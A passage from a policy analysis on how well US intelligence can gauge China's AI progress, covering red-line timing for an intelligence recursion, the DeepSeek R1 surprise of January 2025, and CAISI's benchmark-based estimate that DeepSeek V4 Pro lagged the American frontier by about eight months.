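Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. Delaney broadly agrees that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the process took about that long. If it were much faster, he thinks, China might not notice in time, and if it were much slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. He concedes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, and that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on its development.

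The answer depends on which milestone we count from. Hendrycks's red line is fully automated research, which is closest to the second milestone in the table, an AI as good as the best human AI researcher. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches that milestone in August 2027 and superintelligence in December, four months later. *Takeoff Forecast* gives median dates of July 2027 and April 2028 for the same two steps, about nine months apart.

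Suppose that a spy needs a month to obtain good evidence and get it out, analysts need a month to check it against other sources, and leaders need a month to agree on a response. By then it is November in the scenario, and the rival's multiplier has risen from 25 to 250, so the evidence describes a project working at a tenth of its present speed. Leaders have one month left to escalate from covert sabotage to cyberattacks to missiles, pausing after each step to find out whether it worked. A total of nine months would leave six for this, which might be enough, and a total of two years would leave plenty.

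A month for collection may also be optimistic. Dean's ten forecasters doubted that the US government would discover even a theft from an American company within a month, although the crime would be domestic and the victim would cooperate fully.

So the reply works well if the process takes years but rather badly if it takes a few months. "Months to years" covers both, and no government could be sure in advance which it faced. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

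AI Futures Project has moved its *AI 2027* forecasts later and then earlier, each time by much more than two months. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months after that, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Estimating a rival's present position should be easier than predicting these dates, but an agency trying to judge how much time it has left needs to do both.

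Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, agencies would have years, and an error of a month would hardly matter. But there would be no obvious point at which to raise the alarm, which would make the red line even harder to draw.

He concludes that the United States should give up on sabotage and aim to withstand whatever AI brings. He recommends that it learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and that it hide and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China hid and dispersed its infrastructure too, American agencies would find it much harder to learn about Chinese AI.

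As a fallback if a recursion turns out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, drawn around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. A government could enforce a line like that without knowing how good its rival's best model was, but a committee could not learn from watching the line whether that rival was two months behind or six.

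## The case that the evidence is public but governments fail to read it

Hendrycks and Arnold disagree about how much states can see of each other's AI projects, but both focus mostly on what a rival hides. Other analysts emphasize how much information about Chinese AI is public. Leading Chinese developers publish research papers and model weights, newspapers profile promising start-ups, and city governments announce computing subsidies. These analysts think the United States already has much of the evidence it needs but is short of people who can interpret it and get senior officials to listen.

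People who make this case mainly cite DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Elizabeth Economy, both fellows of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, discussed the company on Economy's podcast (Economy and Zegart, 2025). Zegart said its success had surprised investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had been following the company for a couple of years.

Zegart also described her own study, which used only public information. A research assistant built AI tools to search the web for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five papers and found detailed information on 201 of them. Zegart reported that 98% had significant training in China and that more than half had never trained anywhere else. Of the 49 who had spent time in the United States, most had stayed for a year.

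This would help a government judge whether turning away Chinese students would slow DeepSeek down, and it required one assistant and no spying. But it doesn't show how good DeepSeek's next model will be, which the committee in *AI 2027* would want to know.

### Why agencies might miss it

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion essay published in The Cipher Brief in early 2025, blames the intelligence community's priorities and rules. Most of the community's collection and analysis still goes to traditional national security threats. The essay finds public signs of DeepSeek's rise as far back as 2023, but a chatbot start-up owned by a hedge fund is easy to overlook in a system built to follow armies and missiles.

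The rules make it hard for analysts to ask for help. Suppose an analyst reads a Chinese paper and wants to ask an American engineer whether its method matters. According to the essayist, the agencies treat that conversation as "foreign intelligence collection", so the analyst must first clear onerous reviews. The essayist concedes that this may have made sense when companies had less to teach the agencies, but thinks it no longer does.

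Nobody outside the agencies can be sure that this diagnosis is right. The essayist admits that it is hard to know how much the agencies knew about DeepSeek, since much of their work is classified, and mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and the essayist infers that the agencies had failed to work out what DeepSeek's progress meant and warn them. That is plausible, but someone may have written a warning that no senior official read, in which case more analysts would not have helped much.

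Easier contact with companies would also carry a risk of biased advice. The engineers best able to judge a Chinese model mostly work for its American competitors. A company that wants tighter export controls has a reason to make the Chinese model sound alarming, and one that wants to reassure investors has a reason to play it down. An agency would need its own experts to recognize when an assessment was slanted.

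### A centre, a team and a direct line

The essay in The Cipher Brief proposes that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, produce regular net assessments of important technologies. A net assessment compares a rival's strengths with one's own. The council would draw on companies in the United States and allied countries, and brief Congress and the public every year. The results would guide what the CIA, the NSA and other agencies collect.

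This matches the takeover scenarios better than an ordinary report on China would, because an agency estimating the lag between unreleased models needs to know what both American and Chinese companies have built. Analysts who can hardly call an American company are badly placed to make that estimate.

The essayist would also turn a small existing office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would analyse evidence from all sources, plan collection and serve as the intelligence agencies' point of contact with technology companies. But it would cover biotechnology, fusion and quantum computing as well as AI, so it might have few people who could understand a paper on training language models.

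Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* for the House Science Committee's April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, pointed out that DeepSeek's impact caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He was mainly concerned that the government lacked people with technical skill, and proposed a dedicated team to analyse foreign models and chips before they made headlines.

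The team's first task would be to predict the abilities of unreleased models from "weights, research, code, or indirect capability signals". Fist does not spell out the method, but analysts could run the developer's last published model themselves, read its recent papers for methods likely to go into the next one, and estimate how many chips the developer has. They could then combine this with information from intelligence agencies and American developers to forecast what the new model might do in areas such as hacking and biology.

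Such a forecast would probably work quite well if the next model were a larger version of the last. It would do worse if the developer had found a new method and kept it secret, which is Arnold's worry about progress in bursts. Fist does not estimate how accurate the team would be.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office could have extrapolated the growth in AI computing and predicted, years earlier, the energy shortage now slowing American data centres. That may well be true, but steady growth in computing is about the easiest trend in AI to extrapolate. The example is weaker evidence of whether an office could tell which of a dozen Chinese laboratories was about to make a breakthrough.

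Staffing the team would be difficult. Fist notes that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. The people building today's best models are often in their twenties, and almost all of them work outside government. He suggests housing the team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because it can hire flexibly and pays relatively well.

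NIST already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist worked when he testified, recommended in a 2026 report that CAISI get at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier proposed the same sum for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, which would presumably have to cover computing as well as salaries.

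The institute cares even more about CAISI's access to decision makers. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official, so that senior officials are more likely to read its warnings. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside American AI companies, which would give the government the American side of a net assessment.

### What the government has told agencies to do

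The US government already treated AI as a security problem before the DeepSeek surprise. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) listed "avoiding strategic surprise" among the benefits of American leadership in AI. In October 2024, Biden gave the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities.

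The review was meant to improve how agencies detect foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and their suppliers. That is a different task from judging how good a foreign company's models are, and an agency could do it well without knowing what DeepSeek was about to release. The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office.

Other parts of the memorandum came closer to what the reformers want. Biden told the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence's office to seek regular contact with AI companies about emerging capabilities. He also ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage, covering chips, capital, skilled workers, computing and electricity. He told the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to try to test at least two frontier models before release, but only with the developers' cooperation,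 which in practice meant American models. A classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI, so it may have gone further.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office work together to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The plan named a lead agency for many other recommendations, but for this one it put none of the five in charge and set no deadline.

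The same plan includes regular "AI net assessments", which resemble the essayist's proposal but are narrower. The Defense Department and the intelligence community are to compare how far the national security establishments of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI tools. A country can have an excellent model in a laboratory but be slow to put AI into its army, so these assessments could be accurate without revealing the lag.

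CAISI's mandates also would not require it to predict what an unreleased Chinese model can do. The White House asked it to research Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* also describes broader security evaluations, which may cover the use of foreign AI systems in the United States.

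CAISI has nevertheless become the most visible result of all this. By August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), it had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a published preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. So the government no longer has to rely on Chinese developers' own claims about what their published models can do.

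It is less clear whether anyone acts on the results. The Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies use CAISI's findings in their decisions, and thought confusion within the industry about what benchmarks mean might partly explain this. CAISI's position was also insecure at first. IAPS researchers counted 17 mentions of it in the Action Plan but noted that no law had established it, and that a later administration could therefore shrink or close it more easily.

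Progress on the intelligence recommendation is harder to judge because agencies have good reasons not to disclose what they collect. The Wilson Center rated seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. According to its summary, two newer presidential memoranda on national security, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12, deal with the American government's access to advanced models and the security of its own systems.

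In 2026, the Institute for Progress was still asking for a classified memorandum that would set objectives for intelligence on the Chinese AI industry and create a joint organisation to pursue them. Either the White House had not issued such a memorandum or the institute did not know about it.

### What the agencies say in public

U.S. intelligence agencies give their main public account of China's AI in the Annual Threat Assessment. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It also says China is using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad.

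The section on AI is little more than a page long. It names no Chinese developer or model, and it does not estimate how far behind China is. Yet the U.S. Intelligence Community gives numerical estimates elsewhere in the same document. It puts al-Qa'ida's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000, and expects the number of missiles threatening the American homeland to rise from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. A range for China's lag, even a wide one, would have been consistent with these estimates.

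The agencies may have such a range and keep it secret, since the assessment's foreword offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. But the public, and legislators without classified access, could learn more about Chinese models from CAISI's evaluations than from the joint assessment by all 18 agencies and organisations.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI had a far larger role in the new US intelligence assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 editions. But the judgement of China's ambitions changed little, since the 2025 edition had already described a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. When Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, presented the new assessment to the Senate, she repeated the 2030 goal and didn't estimate how far China lags behind the United States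 either.

### What a rival chooses to publish

The main objection to relying on public evidence is that it shows only what a rival chooses to publish. A developer can release an older model while withholding its newest one, and can publish a selective account of how it built the model it released. Zegart notes that DeepSeek released its weights but not its training data, so outsiders argued about whether it had trained on the outputs of American models. Public evidence therefore didn't show how much of its ability DeepSeek owed to American companies, which was one of the things Washington most wanted to know.

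Fist complains that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek relied entirely on the company's own analysis of its abilities, and he wants the government to do its own analysis. The government can test an open-weight model itself. Other public evidence comes from people with no wish to protect the developer's secrets, such as a city official advertising subsidies.

Reading public evidence works only while the rival keeps publishing. American companies used to be much more open. The Institute for Progress recalls that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020. By mid-2025, according to Zegart, most American companies kept their methods secret while Chinese ones published theirs. Washington could therefore learn more from open sources than Beijing could, whereas Dean's forecasters expected Beijing to learn more from spying.

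Chinese developers could also become more secretive, whether for profit or on government orders. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China moves most of its AI research to a guarded site. A sudden end to publication would suggest that something had changed, but companies also stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons. It also would not reveal how good the next model was.

The reformers' full proposal is to combine public evidence with spying. The essayist in The Cipher Brief wants the agencies to use analysis of technology trends to decide what they try to collect. This seems sensible, since a spy is more likely to find something useful if an expert has already worked out which laboratory matters and what to look for there.

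The Institute for Progress has the most detailed version. It wants the CIA, the NSA and the FBI to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and computer systems through a joint organisation housed in one place. Analysts in several agencies would see the raw intercepts and agents' reports, and outside AI specialists would help to interpret them. This plan needs much the same access to Chinese laboratories as Hendrycks's does, though someone in Washington would understand the intelligence collected.

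## What the DeepSeek surprise of January 2025 shows

DeepSeek hid very little of its work, yet it still surprised Washington. January 2025 is therefore a useful test of all three views, as long as we distinguish who was surprised and by what. Some people had followed the company for more than a year, while others first heard of it when Nvidia's shares fell.

### Twenty months in public

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading and owned about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and it named the new company DeepSeek in May. That month, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Lily Yu in an interview for the Chinese outlet Waves (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023) that the goal was artificial general intelligence, that DeepSeek would start with language models, and that it hoped to publish most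 of its results.

In January 2024, DeepSeek published its approach to "mixture of experts", a design in which a model has many small parts and uses only a few at a time. Its V2 model, released on 6 May, combined this design with a method that uses much less memory during a conversation. Yu interviewed Liang again in July, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of that interview. By Yu's account, V2 cost about one-seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices.

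By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had also previewed a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September. ArnoldIT's blog post *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (31 December 2024) repeated ChinaTalk's claim that DeepSeek's model had beaten o1. DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, three weeks later.

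DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company put the cost of training it at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* rates R1 on par with OpenAI's o1 in benchmark performance.

A week before R1's release, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Framework, meant to control how advanced AI spread around the world. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes US policy as swinging from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" between the two events.

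Technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, and Nvidia lost $600 billion in value, a one-day record. The timing is odd, because the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. TechSpot attributed the fall to the claim that training had been cheap. A Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, attributed it to the free chatbot that DeepSeek had launched the week before.

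Gregory Allen offers an explanation for the delay in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House hearing where Fist also spoke. Users of free chatbots had never seen a model display its reasoning, and they liked it. Their enthusiasm attracted media coverage, which drove share prices down. If Allen is right, investors learned that week that DeepSeek was popular, but they learned very little about its technology that they could not have read earlier.

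### Who was surprised

Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the intelligence community was "caught off guard", according to an Economist article that also appeared in Mint as *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). Warner sees a lot of classified material, so his statement is better evidence than a commentator's guess. But the article doesn't specify whether DeepSeek, its model or the price surprised the agencies.

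Six months earlier, Warner himself had seemed unsure what to make of DeepSeek. In Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), published two days after the market fall, he asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. Senator John Cornyn said "somebody" had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying.

R1's weights had been online for nine days by then, so the government could have tested the model. It may have done so, and a senator couldn't repeat a classified briefing to reporters. But "somebody suggested to me this morning" would be an odd way for a senator to describe an intelligence assessment.

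Senior officials in both administrations said they were surprised too, according to the essay in The Cipher Brief. In her conversation with Economy, Zegart called the episode a "near miss". She worries more that China might gain a technological advantage that the United States notices too late to match.

Brian Chau, an AI entrepreneur, described the mood in Washington in his essay *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025). In an extract in his newsletter, From the New World, he says he never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024. He thinks common knowledge among engineers and academics takes about two years to reach Washington, so people there began talking about DeepSeek sooner than he expected. This is one man's experience and isn't evidence of what was discussed in classified meetings.

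Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, told a conference in June 2025 that the company had briefed senior officials before it released its first reasoning model, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. As The Washington Times (2025) reported, OpenAI told them that it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later.

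These officials had an estimate in months that was about right, but by Mulligan's account R1 still jarred the government. She explained that OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to catch up first. OpenAI had estimated its lead over its competitors in general, so officials could not tell from the estimate which company or country was closest behind.

DeepSeek may not have been the first to catch up with OpenAI. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. It beat R1 on the only three benchmarks that Google reported. If Google's model counts, an American company caught up first, almost unnoticed, about four months after OpenAI's briefing.

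### Who had been watching

SemiAnalysis had recognised DeepSeek's importance eight months before R1. The day after V2's release, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that it was better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run. V2 was not far behind GPT-4, and DeepSeek had used about a twentieth of the computation to train it. They concluded that Chinese companies were "now competitive", and thought DeepSeek's paper was probably the most informative of the year.

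Others had also noticed. ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" before the end of 2024. Yu's second article quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. Angelo Calvello, an investment consultant writing in Institutional Investor, lists coverage by Bloomberg and the Financial Times in mid-2024, admiring posts on Reddit and more than ten research papers. He concludes that R1 should not have surprised anyone.

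Economy recalled a meeting in Southern California at which she and some other China specialists were surprised by DeepSeek, but the people from AI companies were not. An agency that relied on its China experts might therefore have relied on the wrong people. Her recollection seems to conflict with the Cipher Brief essay, which says that many leading American developers were surprised, and with Mulligan's account of OpenAI. The accounts may differ because some people at AI companies had read more Chinese papers than others.

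These early signs are easy to overstate. Calvello's evidence includes an obscure blog that called DeepSeek a "game-changer", a term bloggers have used for many AI companies. The Cipher Brief essayist mentions a 2023 Chinese profile that described DeepSeek's "massive" office of 1,950 square metres, but many companies with bigger offices have never built a notable model.

A fair test would also count the companies that looked just as promising in 2024 and then disappointed. Neither Yu nor Patel and Nishball try this. Yu counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models in July 2024, and Patel and Nishball gave DeepSeek a few paragraphs in a long article about OpenAI's many rivals. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) finds that V3's architecture was not a surprise but, more candidly than most, adds that this judgement is made with hindsight.

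Even people in China may have overlooked DeepSeek. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek*, written for ChinaTalk the day after the market fall, that China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the price war in May, which involved some of China's largest technology companies. People may have known DeepSeek as a cheap supplier but not considered it a contender for the best model.

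Liang's own statements might have misled a careful reader. In July 2024 he estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently, for a total of four times as much. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that each year better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a quarter, so Liang's figure amounts to very roughly a year's lag. An analyst who took him at his word might have expected a Chinese counterpart to o1 in about September 2025, but R1 arrived in January 2025.

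### The company, the model and the price

People who call DeepSeek a surprise may mean that they had never heard of the company, that its model was better than they expected, or that it seemed to have cost so little. The first is the hardest to excuse, because an official could have learned from one magazine interview in 2023 that DeepSeek existed, what it was trying to build and who paid for it.

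R1's ability was much harder to predict. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained V3's base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Training made it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the 16, and less likely to produce answers like the rest.

The researchers gave this early version no human examples of reasoning to copy, but its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They then added several more rounds of training to make the final R1 more readable and more useful for ordinary tasks.

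Satellites could not have shown analysts that DeepSeek's training for reasoning was working. Patel and colleagues explain that this kind of training was new and brought large gains for fairly little computing power, so a follower could catch up faster than usual. An analyst who knew this could have guessed, much as OpenAI did, that someone would soon match o1, but would still have had to guess who.

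The V3 report, as revised in February 2025, says that DeepSeek used one of its R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. The company must therefore have had a working reasoning model before it finished V3. A spy inside DeepSeek might have been able to report this, though by then the public also had a strong hint from DeepSeek's preview of its reasoning model.

After the release, many people overrated R1. Patel and colleagues complain that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, and note that OpenAI had already shared results for o3, a much stronger model. Allen says DeepSeek's January models matched the best American models of summer 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that R1 matched o1, which OpenAI did not announce until September.

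Allen also says that American companies already knew some of DeepSeek's efficiency methods but had kept them to themselves, while other methods were new. The public and the media took all of them for new discoveries. To tell them apart, an intelligence analyst would have needed to know what American companies were doing in private.

Commentators compared DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million with everything that American companies spend on development, although the V3 report had stated that it covered only the model's official training. Epoch AI finds it implausible that DeepSeek misreported the cost. The figure was also for V3, not R1. DeepSeek disclosed R1's additional training cost of $294,000 only later, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

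### Collecting, analysing and warning

An intelligence agency can fail to collect a fact, collect it but misjudge what it means, or understand it but fail to warn the people who need to know, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

Poor intelligence collection is unlikely to explain why officials had not heard of DeepSeek, because the information was publicly available and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Either the agencies thought the company unimportant, which would be a failure of analysis, or someone saw its importance but the warning never reached senior officials.

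The confusion over cost was a failure of analysis, at least among investors and commentators. DeepSeek stated the caveat in the introduction to its paper, and an analyst who understood how companies train models could have explained it to the White House in December. Any such explanation had not reached the senators who were still wondering in late January whether China was lying.

Intelligence collection may also have failed to show how capable R1 would be. DeepSeek's staff knew before anyone else how well the new training was going, and there is no public sign that an American agency had a source among them. Once R1 was public, though, agencies could judge its ability without a source. If nobody in government had tested it by 29 January, analysis was too slow, and if somebody had, the results were not being shared widely enough.

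The agencies' files are classified, so all of this evidence concerns what reached officials. Warner's remark and the officials' surprise are consistent with the CIA having written a paper on DeepSeek that officials never read, or having written none. The public record therefore supports the claim that nobody warned policymakers effectively, but it doesn't show what the agencies knew.

Even a good warning might not have led to quick action. Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that Nvidia was legally selling China modified chips that undermined the new export controls. DeepSeek reported training V3 on chips of this kind. The government did not block the sales until October 2023. That delay of about ten months was five times as long as the whole American lead in *AI 2027*.

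### What it means for the three views

The episode counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's view that agencies hardly need a reason to watch a competitor's AI work. American agencies had a strong motive and free access to DeepSeek's research, but they still did not prepare the officials they serve. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that R1 was not an attempt to build superintelligence, and that agencies would watch a giant state project much more closely.

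That is fair, but an agency that followed the argument about large, hot buildings and looked for the biggest data centres would probably not have watched DeepSeek. The company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, had about 150 employees.

The episode supports Arnold's argument better. He expects governments to both underestimate and overestimate rivals, and Americans did both within a few weeks. Washington underestimated DeepSeek before R1, and much of the public and many investors overestimated it afterwards. R1 also fits his warning that progress can come in bursts. The episode gives less support to his fears about deception and escalation. DeepSeek published its main method along with the model, and the false alarm cost investors a lot of money but didn't lead to sabotage.

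The DeepSeek surprise most strongly supports the view that the evidence is public but governments fail to read it, although the example makes that view look stronger than it is. DeepSeek was unusually open, and people can list the missed signs only because the company published so many.

An official who had read everything DeepSeek published up to 19 January 2025 would have known V3 well, and could have guessed from the preview that a strong reasoning model was coming. She would have been ahead of almost everyone in Washington. The committee in *AI 2027* needs to know more than she would have, and DeepCent shows outsiders no preview of its newest model.

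### A second surprise in June 2026?

Chau saw little change in Washington's thinking in the months after R1, when people kept discussing export controls and infrastructure much as before. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had closed in on the leading American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". If the report is right, the agencies had underestimated foreign developers again, 17 months after R1 and almost a year after the AI Action Plan recommended that they study foreign frontier projects.

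The article offers very little support for the claim, which the reporters make themselves rather than attribute to officials. Just before it, they cite unnamed officials for a different point, that the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helps explain the urgency of a warning that week from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The article quotes no official on what the agencies had expected, and it does not give their earlier forecast or the size of the error.

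NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, doesn't fill the gap, because it names neither China nor Japan and mentions no misjudgement of foreign progress. It predicts that frontier models will exceed "current industry expectations" and urges executives to fix security flaws faster. Axios quotes its line that the timeline is months rather than years, but that line is about AI's effect on cyber security. The officials who signed the statement run agencies that protect computer networks and don't normally estimate how good a foreign laboratory's next model will be.

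The article's Chinese example is much stronger than its Japanese one. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run, which is decent evidence that a Chinese company was close to the frontier. Fugu Ultra, from Japan's Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models and relies on the work of American laboratories, so it is poor evidence that Japan can train a frontier model of its own.

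The article also quotes Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, who thinks it quite possible that Chinese developers have much better models than they have released. That possibility would worry the committee in *AI 2027* a great deal, but Stamos cited no evidence for it.

Axios may still be right, since reporters often learn more from officials than they can quote. But the March threat assessment did not estimate how far China lags, so outsiders have no official forecast to check the claim against.

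## How far China's models lag and why estimates differ

Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can download one and test it, but estimates of how far China lags still differ widely. In April 2026 Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. An official who had read only one of these figures would tell a committee like the one in *AI 2027* either that the race was nearly level or that there was time to stop and check, depending on which figure it was.

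### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can mark, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To compare it with older models, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

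Averaging the percentages would be misleading, because 90% on an easy benchmark may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. CAISI instead used an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, from the full record of who answered what correctly. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

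chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It reports ability in points, much like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a 200-point lead by about three. One unit in the formula is therefore about 174 points.

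Suppose an exam has 300 tasks: 100 with a difficulty of 700 points, 100 at 900 and 100 at 1,100. The formula predicts that a model with an ability of 800 will solve about 64 of the easiest tasks, 36 of the middle ones and 15 of the hardest, or 115 in all. So a new Chinese model that solves 115 tasks gets a rating of 800. To find its lag, we look up when an American model first reached that rating. If that was last August and it is now April, the lag is eight months.

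V4 Pro's real rating was 800, plus or minus 28 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, was rated 1,260 and would solve about 257 of the 300 tasks in the example. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so the estimated lag was eight months.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the best American rating rose by about 54 points a month, so a 28-point margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only the statistical error on this set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, so the change of benchmarks shortened the estimated lag by six months.

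### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders cannot check two of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on both. On ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%. On PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software between programming languages, the scores were 78% and 44%. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the other seven benchmarks. A Chinese reader could fairly object that much of the gap this American agency found comes from questions it will not make public.

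Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, though, because developers can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to make sure that it was running the model properly. The largest difference, 71% against 32%, came on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public, although it estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks.

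The best evidence for the figure comes from outside the government. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and V4 Pro, released eight and a half months later, scores 149.2. The index shares some public benchmarks with the government's evaluation, so it is not a fully independent check, but it does show that the result doesn't depend on PortBench.

Another complaint is about how CAISI compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of a similar American model. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text, the unit by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

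The rule excluded the expensive American models from the comparison, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Chinese models are only slightly cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which it found about equally good at short hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28.

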